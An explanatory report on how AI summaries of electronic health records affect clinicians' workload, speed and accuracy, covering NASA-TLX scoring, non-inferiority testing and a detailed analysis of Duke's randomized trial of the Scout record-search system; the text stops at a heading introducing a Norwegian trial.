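# AI synthesis of patient data: effects on clinicians' workload, speed and accuracy

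## The claim and how workload, speed and accuracy are measured

Before seeing a patient, a clinician usually reads the patient's electronic health record, which holds notes, test results, medicines and letters from earlier care. This reading, called chart review, may take a minute for a healthy thirty-year-old, but it can take longer than the visit for someone with several chronic illnesses. In *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views*, Emén, Torsvik and colleagues (2026) gave 29 physicians the real records of three such patients. One was a 74-year-old man with repeated emergency admissions, failing nutrition and low blood pressure caused by his heart failure treatment. His record ran to 997 pages, and the other two to 1,863 and 3,050. The physicians took an average of 24 minutes and 20 seconds to go through one record and write up the patient's situation, even though a colleague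 had already prepared summaries for them.

According to *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties*, American physicians in outpatient practice spend 5.8 hours in electronic health records for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, including 1.1 hours on chart review.

The clinician preparing to see the 74-year-old first has to find the relevant documents, which may be in hospital, general practice and home-care notes. The clinician then selects what bears on today's problem, say dizziness, and combines it into an account, for example that the dose of a heart drug went up in March and the falls began in April. Next, the clinician judges that the drug is probably lowering his blood pressure too far, and then decides to reduce the dose.

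Data synthesis means finding, selecting and combining information about one patient from many sources into a usable account. Diagnostic or treatment advice suggests what the patient has or what to do. "The dose rose in March and the falls began in April" is synthesis, and "reduce the dose" is advice. The border is not perfectly sharp, because placing those two facts side by side already hints at a cause. The distinction still matters because the typical failures differ. A poor synthesis leaves out a fact that the clinician needed (an omission) or states one that is not in the record, whereas advice can be poor even when the facts behind it are complete and correct.

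AI systems can now do part of the synthesis. Most are language models, systems trained on text that can answer questions, summarise and draft. The claim is that clinicians who use them take less time, spend less mental effort and make decisions that are no less accurate. Researchers can test these three parts separately, and one can hold while another fails. A clinician may finish sooner but find the work more tiring, or find it easier but make a worse decision because the summary omitted an important letter.

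### Effort: the NASA Task Load Index

Cognitive workload is the mental effort a task demands of a person, relative to that person's capacity. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate it themselves. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire that NASA developed in the 1980s for aviation. *A scoping review of cognitive load assessment tools suitable for clinicians* found 21 ways of measuring load in 49 clinical articles, and NASA-TLX was the most common self-report measure.

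After finishing a task, the person rates it on six scales, which NASA's manual defines as follows:

- Mental demand: how much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task required.
- Physical demand: how much physical activity it required.
- Temporal demand: how much time pressure the person felt.
- Performance: how successful and satisfied the person felt.
- Effort: how hard the person had to work to reach that level of performance.
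- Frustration: how insecure, discouraged, irritated or stressed the person felt.

Each rating becomes a number from 0 to 100. The performance scale runs from "good" to "poor" while the others run from "low" to "high", so a higher number always means more load. The manual warns that the performance scale's order has confused people.

In the original procedure the person also sees all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks, in each pair, the one that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5, and the weights add up to 15. The overall score is then:

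weighted score = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

Many researchers skip the pairs and take a plain average, known as the raw score:

raw score = (mental + physical + temporal + performance + effort + frustration) ÷ 6

The choice of scoring method can change the result considerably. In *Association of the Usability of Electronic Health Records With Cognitive Workload*, Mazur, Mosaly and colleagues (2019) had 38 trainee physicians work through test results in a simulated record. Twenty used the hospital's standard display and 18 used a redesigned one, and neither display included AI. The standard group's mean ratings were 66 for mental demand, 18 for physical demand, 49 for temporal demand, 37 for performance, 59 for effort and 45 for frustration. The table shows those ratings scored by four methods.

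| Version | How the score comes about | Standard display |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted | Weighted ratings, summed and divided by 15 | 53 of 100 |
| Raw | Mean of six ratings | 46 of 100 |
| Raw, physical demand left out | Mean of five ratings | 51 of 100 |
| Four-item task load | Sum of mental, physical, temporal and effort ratings | 192 of 400 |

Every row describes the same work. Physical demand hardly counts in the weighted score, because almost no one working at a desk picked it as a source of load, but it makes up a sixth of the raw score and lowers it. Scores can therefore be compared within a study, but between studies only if they were calculated the same way.

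Researchers have argued over the weights for decades. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies that used or discussed the questionnaire she had helped to create. Twenty-nine of them compared the raw and weighted scores. Some found the raw score more sensitive to changes in the task, some less and some equally so, and she concluded that "it seems you can take your pick". Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, still defend the full procedure. Among the seven people in their small survey who completed it, the weighted score was 65, compared with 52 for the raw score. The full procedure also took nearly twice as long, a median of 156 seconds against 81, and respondents found it more frustrating. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in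 HCI?*, consider the weighting obsolete and describe the raw version as the recommended one. Under the weighting, a scale that loses all its comparisons drops out of the score, and no scale can count for more than a third.

*Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index* (Said, Gozdzik and colleagues, 2020) pooled 1,160 questionnaires, leaving out physical demand, from anaesthesia and intensive care staff doing patient-monitoring tasks on a computer. Scores rose when the researchers distracted participants with sums, and were lower after tasks that participants got right. Both results are what a measure of workload should show, so they support using the raw score in clinical settings, at least for brief tasks with a clear answer.

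The four-item version is called Physician Task Load or provider task load. In *Perceived Electronic Health Record Usability as a Predictor of Task Load*, Melnick, Harry and colleagues (2020) used it to survey 848 American physicians about a typical recent working day and found a mean of 262.5 out of 400. They left out performance and frustration because answers to those two items clustered with answers to a burnout questionnaire, and they wanted to study load and burnout separately. *Burnout and Cognitive Load Among Primary Care Clinicians* kept all six scales but asked about the past month. Questions about a typical day or the past month suit a study of whether months with a new tool have changed working life, but they are of little use for assessing a particular summary. The four-item version also lacks the frustration scale, which would most directly measure irritation with a faulty tool.

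Even a correctly scored workload rating needs careful interpretation. Hart knew of no agreed point on the scale at which workload becomes too high. Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve, so a fall from 80 to 60 does not mean that actual load fell by a quarter. They also describe a distinction between the peak load during a task, its average intensity and the total accumulated over the task. An AI summary that halves reading time could halve the total load but leave the average intensity unchanged, or even raise it if the remaining minutes are spent on difficult checking. A single rating at the end combines all three in unknown proportions.

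### What self-report misses

In Mazur and colleagues' study, the total questionnaire score showed no significant benefit from the redesigned display, but physicians' blink rates and handling of test results did differ. Overall questionnaire scores on the two displays were 53 and 49, which was not a statistically significant difference. The researchers also filmed the participants' eyes. People tend to blink less when a visual task absorbs them, and physicians blinked 16 times a minute on the standard display and 24 on the redesigned one. The difference in behaviour was larger still. Some simulated patients had a worrying earlier result and had then missed their follow-up appointment. Physicians using the standard display dealt with 34 of 90 such results correctly, and those using the redesigned display with 62 of 81.

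*The Impact of Electronic Health Records on Family Physicians* (Shah, Monkman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch. Sixteen physicians interviewed actors playing patients by video while using the electronic record. The physicians' raw scores did not correlate significantly with how much they used the computer, yet the recordings showed hesitations, filler words and nervous self-touching when they dealt with the screen and the patient at the same time. The finding is tentative because only one person coded the recordings, and nonverbal signs were coded in only 18 of the 32 interviews.

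Earlier events also affect workload ratings. Rölfing, Nørskov and colleagues (2019), in *Failure affects subjective estimates of cognitive load through a negative carry-over effect*, followed 42 trainee surgeons through 3,860 simulated hip operations. Although told to rate only the latest procedure, trainees who had failed several of the previous three or five attempts gave higher workload ratings. Their reaction times, measured during the operation, showed no such effect.

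The most awkward gap in workload measures is that they can miss problems a person has not noticed. *Measurement of Mental Workload in Clinical Medicine* points out that novices may show less workload than more experienced trainees because they do not yet appreciate the difficulties. Similarly, a clinician who does not notice that a fluent summary omits an allergy has no reason to report strain.

Rölfing and colleagues' reaction-time test is a secondary task. Participants respond to a signal, such as an arrow on a screen, while doing the main job, and slower responses suggest that the main job is using more of their limited mental capacity. *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing* describes another form, in which the added task creates load and researchers watch whether performance on the main job suffers. Secondary tasks measure load during the work and do not depend on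 opinion. However, *Development and Validation of Two Instruments* notes that they interrupt the work and add load of their own, which makes them hard to justify with real patients.

Eye tracking is less intrusive. As mental load rises, pupils widen and quick eye movements slow down, according to *Cognitive Ergonomics*, a review of ways to lighten outpatient work. A camera can also show which parts of a summary a clinician looked at and whether they looked at the source note. But pupils do not always widen as a task gets harder. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* describes a computer game in which pupils were widest at moderate difficulty and narrower when the game was easy or very hard.

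Each method misses something, so it makes sense to combine them. Marjanovic, De Simone and colleagues (2017), in *A new global and comprehensive model for ICU ventilator performances evaluation*, did this with 20 intensive care physicians trying out unfamiliar ventilators. They recorded NASA-TLX scores, pupil diameter, heart rate and whether each physician completed set tasks within two minutes. Only 10 of the 49 articles in the scoping review of clinical load measures used both subjective and objective methods.

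### Time

Every certified record system keeps an audit log of who opened, edited or printed what, and when. Logs cost almost nothing to collect and cover thousands of clinicians, which makes them the natural source for studies of tools in everyday use. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviewed 102 studies based on logs and found that only eight reported any validation of their measures. Definitions varied widely, with seven different clock periods for work "outside normal hours" alone.

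The main difficulty is interpreting gaps in the log. If a log shows nothing for three minutes, the clinician may have been reading a note or may have left the room. Shah and colleagues stopped counting time as active after five seconds without a keystroke or mouse movement, a rule they took from the maker of their record system. Emén and colleagues counted the whole time a page stayed open, whatever the physician was doing. If someone reads a one-page AI summary for 40 seconds without touching the keyboard or mouse, the first rule counts five seconds and the second counts 40, so the first can make a summary look quicker to use than it is.

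Researchers must also decide whether each click counts as chart review or another activity. Emén and colleagues cite earlier research in which chart review takes 30–40% of time in the record, whereas the American outpatient figures above work out at 19%. Specialty and setting may explain part of that gap, and definitions may well explain some of the rest. To check audit logs against direct observation, *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* used observers to time 101 visits. The log-in and log-off times they recorded agreed closely on average with those in the log. This supports using logs to time the start and end of record use, but it doesn't establish what the clinician did in between.

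"Faster" can also refer to several quantities. Time on a task is how long one piece of work takes, such as reviewing a chart. Time to a decision runs from when the clinician opens the case to the diagnosis or order, including thinking, phone calls and waiting for results. Throughput is the number of patients a clinician or clinic sees in a day. A gain in one may not produce a gain in the others. *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians* reports that, across 211 observed visits, in-person appointments lasted 23.9 minutes on average, with 35% of that time spent on the record. If a tool saved two minutes in each of ten such appointments, the clinician would gain 20 minutes, which is too short for another average appointment, so throughput would not change. The clinician might still benefit by going home earlier.

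For a single chart review, the saving from an AI system is:

saving = manual search time − (prompting + waiting + reading + checking + repairing)

Manual search time here includes reading whatever the search finds. In an invented example, a clinician needs 12 minutes to review a chart by hand. With an AI system, the same clinician spends half a minute typing a request, half a minute waiting, two minutes reading the summary, three minutes checking it against the notes and one minute correcting it. The total is seven minutes, which saves five. If the record is messier, and checking takes eight minutes and correcting takes two and a half, the total is 13.5 minutes, a minute and a half longer than the manual review.

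The verification burden is the time spent checking and repairing a summary, which is four minutes in the easier case and ten and a half in the harder one. A hurried clinician can skip this work. Accepting the first summary without checking it against the notes saves nine minutes instead of five, and this would look like the better result in a study that timed the work but did not score its quality. Speed measurements therefore mean little unless the researchers also scored the accuracy of the same work.

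### Accuracy

Researchers score accuracy by comparing the clinician's work with a standard, and the clearest standard is a known diagnosis. They choose past cases in which a biopsy, an operation or the later course of the illness established the diagnosis, withhold it and ask clinicians to work it out. This makes scoring simple, but it favours cases with a single correct answer, and much of medicine consists of managing conditions that have already been diagnosed.

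For open-ended work, experts write a rubric, which lists the points a good answer should contain and the marks for each. A rubric for the 74-year-old's chart might award marks for the dose change, the falls, the weight loss and the follow-up plan. It can also deduct marks for false statements and count omissions separately. In Shah and colleagues' study, two family physicians experienced in marking certification examinations scored each interview against the examination's standards. Other studies decide the correct action in advance. Mazur and colleagues counted a result as properly handled if the physician ordered the right referral or arranged for staff to rebook the missed appointment.

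A rubric reflects the views of whoever wrote it, so careful studies use more than one rater and report how often they agree. They also blind raters to whether a clinician worked with AI, to guard against bias for or against it. Blinding can fail if AI-assisted answers are recognisably longer or more polished, and raters may then give higher scores for fluency.

The difficulty of the cases matters as much as the scoring. In Mazur and colleagues' study, physicians acted correctly on 118 of 120 newly abnormal results with the standard display and on all 108 with the redesigned one. On those results alone, the two displays would have looked equally safe. The difference appeared only with patients who had missed their appointments, where physicians had to search for information to keep track of the problem. A trial of AI summaries on short, tidy records could likewise find no loss of accuracy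 because there was so little to miss.

### What "no less accurate" requires

The accuracy part of the claim is that AI-assisted decisions are not worse. Failing to find a difference is not enough to show this, so researchers test for non-inferiority, which means that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin they fixed in advance.

Suppose researchers test whether clinicians diagnose as accurately with AI summaries as they do when searching records by hand. Before starting, the researchers decide that they could accept a drop in accuracy of up to five percentage points. They test 100 cases with each method, and clinicians get 80 right by hand and 78 right with AI summaries, a difference of −2 points. With so few cases the estimate is rough, and the 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −13 to +9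 points. The interval includes zero, so the researchers may correctly report no significant difference. But it also includes drops larger than five points, so the trial has not established non-inferiority.

The test is whether the lower end of the interval stays above the margin:

lower limit of (accuracy with AI − accuracy by hand) > −margin

With 2,000 cases per method and the same percentages, the interval narrows to about −4.5 to +0.5. All of it lies above −5, and the AI summaries are non-inferior. With 5,000 cases per method it would run from about −3.6 to −0.4. The summaries would then be both significantly worse than manual search and non-inferior to it, since the loss is real but smaller than the margin. (These figures treat every case as independent. When each clinician handles many cases, the intervals are wider.)

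Mazur and colleagues' study is an example of the problem. Physicians took 238 seconds on the standard display and 236 on the redesigned one, which the paper reports as no difference. The 95% interval ran from −49 to 52 seconds, so the study was too small to rule out that the redesign added or saved about a fifth of the working time.

The value of a non-inferiority finding also depends on its margin. A five-point margin allows up to one additional wrong diagnosis in every twenty patients. Easy cases and careless scoring both tend to make two methods look alike, which makes a finding of non-inferiority more likely.

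### Trial designs and their biases

In a parallel-group trial, researchers randomly assign each clinician to one method and compare the groups. In a crossover trial, every clinician uses both methods, in random order. *Investigating Information Visualization to Combat Information Overload in Electronic Health Records* is the protocol for a crossover trial in which each clinician works through two cases in each of two record displays while an eye tracker records their gaze, and fills in NASA-TLX after each pair of cases.

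A crossover gives more precise estimates because it compares each clinician with himself or herself. This removes most of the variation that arises because people differ greatly in how fast they read and how they use a rating scale. NASA-TLX scores in Mazur and colleagues' study had a standard deviation of about 15 points. With that spread, a study of two separate groups of 20 can estimate a difference to within roughly 10 points either way. A crossover with 20 clinicians can estimate it to within about 5 points, assuming that each person's two ratings correlate at 0.7.

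When each clinician works under both conditions, the first can affect the second. Clinicians get better at the study's tasks with practice, or get tired, and Rölfing and colleagues' surgeons carried their frustration from one rating to the next. Hart lists the same problem among the scale's weaknesses, noting that people rate a task partly by contrast with the one they have just finished. Any summary may feel like a relief after an hour of manual searching. Randomizing the order balances these effects on average, provided they are equally strong in both directions. They may not be if an AI summary teaches clinicians what to look for and so improves their later manual searches. Clinicians also cannot do the same case twice, because they would remember the answer, so researchers have to use different cases and divide the harder ones between the methods.

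A parallel-group trial avoids the carry-over effects of a crossover trial but needs more participants. In small samples, the groups can differ by chance. In Mazur and colleagues' study, 9 of the 20 participants using the standard display were in internal medicine and 3 were in paediatrics. Of the 18 using the redesigned display, 5 were in internal medicine and 6 were in paediatrics. In both designs, clinicians know whether they are using the new tool, and those who hope it works may rate it more favourably.

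### Handing over part of the work

Letting an AI system search the patient record is a form of cognitive offloading, which means handing part of a mental task to a tool or another person. Clinicians have long done this with checklists, calculators and junior colleagues. Offloading frees their attention for other things. Whether this helps depends on how they use that attention and how reliable the tool or person is.

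Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It can involve omissions as well as errors. For example, if a summary omits kidney disease, the clinician may not look for it. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a tool takes over the task. Researchers can detect automation bias in a short trial by planting mistakes in the output, but deskilling takes months or years to appear.

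The classic statement of the worry is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers automate partly because they consider human operators unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks they could not automate. The operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching because their attention flags within about half an hour when very little happens. Taking over is difficult because skills fade without use, and an operator who has not been running the process needs time to work out its current state. Operators also need more skill to handle the abnormal conditions that require them to take over than they need for routine running. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may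 need the greatest investment in operator training.

Chart review fits the argument in one important respect, because a clinician who searches through old notes also builds a picture of the patient. Someone who starts from a finished summary has to judge whether it is complete without having done the search that would reveal a gap. The argument fits less well in other respects, since clinicians still talk to patients, examine them and make decisions every working day, while a control-room operator may go months without touching the controls.

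## The Duke trial of a language model that searches patient records

A trial at Duke Health, a group of hospitals and clinics in North Carolina, put clinicians in the position Bainbridge's argument warns about, judging a finished summary. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026) measured time, workload and accuracy on the same cases, so it is probably the most direct test of the claim so far. Participants prepared clinical summaries either from the electronic record alone or with Scout, a language-model system that searches one patient's record and writes an answer with links to its sources. With Scout, they took about six minutes per case instead of nearly ten and reported less workload, and blinded raters scored their work no lower.

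### How Scout answers a request

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, Duke's in-house development group, built Scout on OpenAI's GPT models. A user opens a patient's record, can narrow the search to certain dates, visits or types of note, and types a request in ordinary language. Suppose the user wants to know whether a new medicine affected the patient's kidney tests. Scout works in four steps:

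1. Planning. A language model, which the developers call the orchestrator, works out what data the request needs and in what order. Here the date of the prescription has to come first, because it determines which test results matter.
2. Retrieval. The orchestrator hands each part of the search to a subagent, a separate language-model process for one kind of data. One looks up the prescription, another selects the kidney results from the right period, and a third picks out relevant passages from the notes.
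3. Writing. Scout combines these into an answer in the format the user asked for, such as a paragraph, a table or a completed form.
4. Linking. Every retrieved item keeps its identifier throughout, so each claim in the answer can carry a citation. Clicking on the citation opens an "evidence card" with the original passage or test result.

Simple requests that need only the notes take a shorter route. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same institute, reports that Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment, so it is, at least by design, a tool for synthesizing data rather than giving advice.

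The citations make checking quicker because the clinician doesn't have to hunt for the source, but they only cover what the answer contains. If the search misses a letter in which another doctor stopped the medicine, nothing on the screen shows that it is missing. In May 2026 the developers also discovered that if a subagent failed after it had begun to return evidence, Scout could, in principle, write an answer with no evidence behind it. Yeh and colleagues describe the failure as rare. The developers fixed it by moving the check for evidence to just before Scout writes its answer.

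### What the participants did

Seven senior physicians each devised a task from their specialty and chose ten patients whose charts they knew. The specialties were nephrology, transplant surgery, oncology, adult cardiology, paediatric cardiology, emergency medicine and psychiatry. Each task was a template to fill in. The nephrology template had ten questions about what had changed since the patient's last visit, including the trend in kidney function, hospital stays and changes in medication. The oncology template was for preparing a patient's case for a tumour board, a meeting where specialists discuss treatment. It covered the tumour's type and stage and every past treatment with its dates.

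Twenty people who did similar work in their normal jobs took part. Seven were attending physicians (fully qualified specialists), three were doctors in training, three were physician assistants or nurse practitioners, and seven were other clinical staff. Each handled the ten cases from one specialty, and the researchers excluded anyone who already knew the patients.

Participants worked through the ten cases in a fixed order, in two blocks of five. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use Scout for the first block or the second. Others in the same specialty used it for the opposite block, so the researchers could compare the two methods on the same patients. During the Scout block, participants could also open the ordinary record to check an answer or fill a gap.

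Participants timed themselves with a stopwatch. The time included typing the request, waiting for Scout and checking its answer, and they stopped the watch when they felt comfortable handing the work over for review. The instructions told them to enter the patient's number before starting the watch, but Scout begins fetching data as soon as a user requests a patient, so the recorded time may have missed a small part of the retrieval. After each case, participants filled in NASA-TLX without the physical demand scale.

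To blind the raters, the researchers removed names from the completed templates, shuffled them and put them into the same format. The physician who had devised each task then scored its templates for accuracy, completeness and relevance, each from 0 to 10. A written rubric defined every score. For accuracy, an 8 meant no clinically significant errors, while a 7 allowed one error of moderate importance, such as naming the wrong class of medicine.

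Gao and colleagues set the non-inferiority margin at −0.5 points, half the distance between neighbouring scores. They reasoned that a smaller loss would not move the average output into a lower category, and the raters agreed that nobody would notice it in practice. However, an average loss of half a point could also mean that half the templates dropped by a full point, for instance from 8 to 7.

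### Time

Scout cut the average time per case by 37.6%, from 9.67 minutes (95% interval 8.29 to 11.28) to 6.03 minutes (5.17 to 7.03). The averages are geometric means, which the researchers used so that a few very slow cases would not dominate. The 95% interval for the reduction is 31.1% to 43.5%, entirely above the 25% cut that the researchers had designed the trial to detect. They found no sign that the order of the two blocks changed the effect, but with 20 participants they could only have detected a large change.

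The trial reported a total saving of 3.64 minutes but did not break down the six minutes with Scout into prompting, waiting, reading, checking and correcting. In a later audit, five of Scout's answers contained 187 separate claims, or about 37 each. If a clinician needed ten seconds to open and read each citation, checking all the citations in one answer would take more than six minutes, longer than participants spent on the average case. Those five answers may have been unusually long, but most participants probably still checked some claims and trusted the rest, and the time saving depends on their doing so.

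Gao and colleagues suggest that the figure may underestimate Scout's benefit because they designed the trial's tasks to take about 5 to 15 minutes, whereas some real work, such as filling in a large registry form, takes much longer by hand. Scout could plausibly save more search time on longer tasks, but longer answers from longer records also give the clinician more to check, and the trial included no such cases.

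### Workload

The raw workload score fell from 32.81 to 24.07, a difference of −8.74 points (−12.02 to −5.46). The table shows the five ratings used to calculate it. On the performance scale, a higher number means participants thought they had done worse.

| Scale | Record alone | With Scout | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 37.58 | 20.98 | −16.61 |
| Temporal demand | 33.42 | 22.41 | −11.01 |
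| Performance | 20.09 | 24.89 | +4.80 |
| Effort | 41.58 | 23.55 | −18.03 |
| Frustration | 31.34 | 27.98 | −3.36 |

Because the researchers left out physical demand, the raw score is the plain average of five ratings:

record alone = (37.58 + 33.42 + 20.09 + 41.58 + 31.34) ÷ 5 = 164.01 ÷ 5 = 32.80

with Scout = (20.98 + 22.41 + 24.89 + 23.55 + 27.98) ÷ 5 = 119.81 ÷ 5 = 23.96

Both are close to the published scores. The small mismatch probably arises because the researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each scale and to the overall score, and 11 of the 200 questionnaires were missing. The improvement was uneven, with effort and mental demand accounting for 34.6 points of the net 44.2-point fall across all five scales.

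The overall score fell by 27%, but the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Impact Report Volume 26* (2026) advertises a "40% reduction in cognitive load". That figure may come from adding up only mental demand, temporal demand and effort, which together fell from 112.6 to 66.9, or about 40%. The sum leaves out the scale with no clear improvement and the one that got worse.

The fall was from a fairly low workload. Participants scored the work at 33 without Scout, whereas physicians using the standard display in Mazur and colleagues' study scored theirs at 51 on the same version of the questionnaire. Cases also took more than a third less time with Scout, so the lower scores may partly reflect less work overall rather than easier work minute by minute.

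### Quality of the finished work

| Measure (0–10) | Record alone | With Scout | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8.08 | 8.28 | +0.20 (−0.20 to 0.61) |
| Completeness | 7.39 | 8.23 | +0.84 (0.44 to 1.24) |
| Relevance | 8.50 | 8.55 | +0.05 (−0.33 to 0.43) |

All three intervals lie above −0.5, so the work done with Scout was non-inferior on every measure. The interval for accuracy includes a loss of up to 0.2 points, which would be the same as one template in five scoring a full point lower.

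Completeness improved with the language model. On the rubric, a 7 means one moderately important element is missing or too thin, and an 8 means only secondary items are missing or too thin, so people searching by hand apparently left out more. The researchers had not planned a test for superiority, but the interval is far enough from zero that chance is an unlikely explanation.

An average can hide a rare but dangerous mistake. A set of templates with one wrong allergy and many small improvements could score the same as a set with neither. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Playbook Appendix of Tools*, written for staff who want to test their own uses of Scout, keeps the trial's three scores and adds a safety rating, which the trial's raters did not have. Under this rating, a single output with potential for serious harm should stop the wider rollout of a task, whatever its other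 scores.

### Why participants thought they had done worse

Participants rated their own performance slightly worse with Scout, by 4.8 points (1.9 to 7.8), although the raters found no decline. Gao and colleagues suggest that searching by hand makes people familiar with the material and therefore more confident in what they write. With Scout, they have to trust a process they cannot see, and they may feel the result is less their own. Participants' only training was a video and a 30-minute meeting, so the difference might shrink with practice.

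The explanation is sensible but untested. The researchers did not report how sure participants were of each answer or which citations they opened, so the results don't show whether doubts about checking caused the lower ratings. The performance scale also combines success and satisfaction, so participants may have given lower ratings because they took less satisfaction in a form that Scout largely filled in. A few participants may have read the scale backwards, a risk noted in NASA's manual, but average ratings of 20 and 25 suggest that most did not.

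Alternatively, the ratings after manual work may have been the misleading ones. Participants left out more when they searched by hand, yet felt they had done better, perhaps because they did not know what they had missed. If so, the lower ratings with Scout reflect a reasonable doubt that participants should also have had after searching by hand. Comparing each participant's rating with the blinded score for the same case would help settle this, but Gao and colleagues do not report that comparison.

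There is little sign so far that practice removes the doubt. In a May 2026 survey that Yeh and colleagues describe, 100 Scout users rated their performance at 72 out of 100 on average. If higher scores meant better performance, this corresponds to 28 on the trial's scale, where lower is better, and is close to the trial's 25. The survey had no comparison group and covered different tasks, so it is weak evidence either way.

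Frustration fell by 3.4 points, with an interval from −8.4 to +1.7. Gao and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear improvement to the mental effort of verification and the adjustment to a new way of working. But the trial was too small to establish whether frustration changed. The interval includes a drop about as large as the fall in the overall score, so there may be no lack of improvement to explain.

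### How often Scout itself was wrong

The raters scored what participants handed in after checking. To assess Scout's own answers, the researchers had another language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, judge one answer for each of the 70 patients. GPT-4.1 split each answer into claims and looked for support, first in the passages Scout had cited and then in the full documents. It flagged 27 claims as hallucinations, for which it found no basis in the record, and 24 as inaccuracies, which it judged to contradict or misrepresent the record. It found neither in 47 answers and rated none of the errors as likely to cause moderate harm.

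People then checked all 187 claims in five of the answers. The judge had passed 170 of them, all correctly. It had flagged the other 17, but 11 of those were supported. Sometimes it had missed evidence that Scout had cited properly. In one explanation, it listed a patient's chronic gum disease as unverifiable and then, in the next sentence, as confirmed in the problem list.

Six of the flagged claims did have problems. Two were true but lacked a proper citation. The other four were wrong because they relied on outdated information that a later note contradicted or put a symptom in the wrong list. None was made up without any related content in the record. Four factual errors in 187 claims is about 2%, but the claims came from only five answers, so there was nearly one error per answer.

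However, those five answers were not typical, because they account for a third of all 51 flags. If the same share of flags were correct in the other answers, the 70 answers would contain about 18 real faults, or one for every four answers. This is a rough guess from a very small sample, but it is more informative than the judge's raw count.

Outdated information is probably the most troubling kind of error here, because the citation leads to a genuine note that supports the claim, and a clinician would have to check later notes to discover the problem. The audit also provides little information about omissions, since the judge checks only the claims that an answer contains. Gao and colleagues call for a fuller analysis of both kinds of error. Testing whether clinicians notice such mistakes requires experiments that plant errors deliberately.

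### How far the result reaches

The accuracy finding applies to summaries. Nearly all the work was extracting and arranging facts from the record. Some templates also required judgement: psychiatrists assessed whether patients met the criteria for treatment-resistant depression, and emergency clinicians replaced vague discharge diagnoses such as "chest pain" with more specific wording. Nobody had to diagnose a new patient or choose a treatment. More complete summaries could well lead to better decisions about diagnosis and treatment, but the researchers did not measure those decisions.

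The mix of participants also limits what the trial can show. Only 7 of the 20 were attending physicians. The largest group was six transplant staff, none of them physicians, who handled 60 of the 200 cases. They do this kind of work every day, so the result is relevant to them, but less so to a specialist preparing for a difficult consultation. Each specialty had only two to six participants, too few to establish where Scout helps most.

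For each specialty, one physician wrote the task, picked the charts and scored all the templates. The researchers did this because a physician who knows the patient is better placed to spot an omission. But one physician's view of a good answer shaped both the template and the scores, and no second rater checked it. The charts may also have been easier to work with than a random selection.

Raters were carefully blinded but may still have recognised Scout's wording or its fuller answers, and the researchers report no test of whether raters could guess when Scout had been used. If they could, any preference for thorough-looking work would have most raised the scores for completeness, the measure that improved. Participants always knew when they were using Scout, which could have influenced their workload ratings and when they stopped the timer.

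The institute that built Scout also ran the trial, and Duke is now licensing the system to other hospitals. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's product page, *Meet Scout*, rounds the time saving up to "40% faster". According to Yeh and colleagues, the follow-up study received no industry or other outside money. Random assignment, blinded scoring and outcomes chosen in advance protect the trial against biased analysis, and its main time result is too large for modest bias to explain. The workload ratings and the finding that accuracy did not fall are more vulnerable to bias, and need to be repeated by researchers with no stake in Scout.

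### From pilot to routine use

While the trial was running, the institute let 213 staff use Scout in their normal work. Between 22 September and 31 December 2025 they submitted 6,641 queries. A language model, using overlapping categories, classed 54% of these as broad summaries or chart reviews and 31% as quick look-ups. Users rated only 277 answers (4%), giving 173 of them a 4 or 5 out of 5 and 60 a 1 or 2. People often left a rating to report a problem, so true satisfaction could be higher. On the other hand, the first users were volunteers who had worked with the institute before.

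Another 567 queries, about 9%, fell under clinical reasoning and decision support. These included requests for possible diagnoses and for assessments of risk before surgery. One later user asked Scout to determine how urgently a patient in the emergency department needed care. Such users were asking for something close to advice, but Scout's developers had tested it mainly on synthesis.

Duke opened Scout to all its physicians and other eligible practitioners on 9 July 2026, after an 11-minute training course. Between September 2025 and 6 August 2026, 2,635 people used it for 80,465 tasks. Of the 342 early users whom Yeh and colleagues followed for at least six months, 46% were active in the sixth month after they started. This continued use suggests that many clinicians find Scout worth their time, as users elsewhere do with similar assistants, but it does not show whether Scout's answers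 were right.

In April 2026, clinicians testing Scout on hospital discharge summaries noticed that it sometimes misread doses written in prose and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the error. The clinicians caught it before any affected summary reached a patient's record. The developers then instructed Scout to copy medication details word for word and never to calculate a dose.

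## Summaries compared with raw notes in controlled tests

Scout both finds information and arranges it, so the Duke results don't show how much each function helped. *The Effect of Information Summarisation and Visualisation Versus Access to More Notes* (Steinsbekk, Emén and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian study, separated the two. It randomly assigned 93 physicians to three versions of the same patients' records, and 90 of them contributed data. One group had notes from a single provider, another had notes from several, and the third had notes from several plus written summaries and timelines in a prototype called DigiTeam. Extra notes alone made no clear difference to the quality of the physicians' work. DigiTeam improved it but saved no measurable time. A physician prepared most of the summaries by hand and AI wrote none of them, so the trial tested data synthesis but not AI.

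### The Norwegian trial

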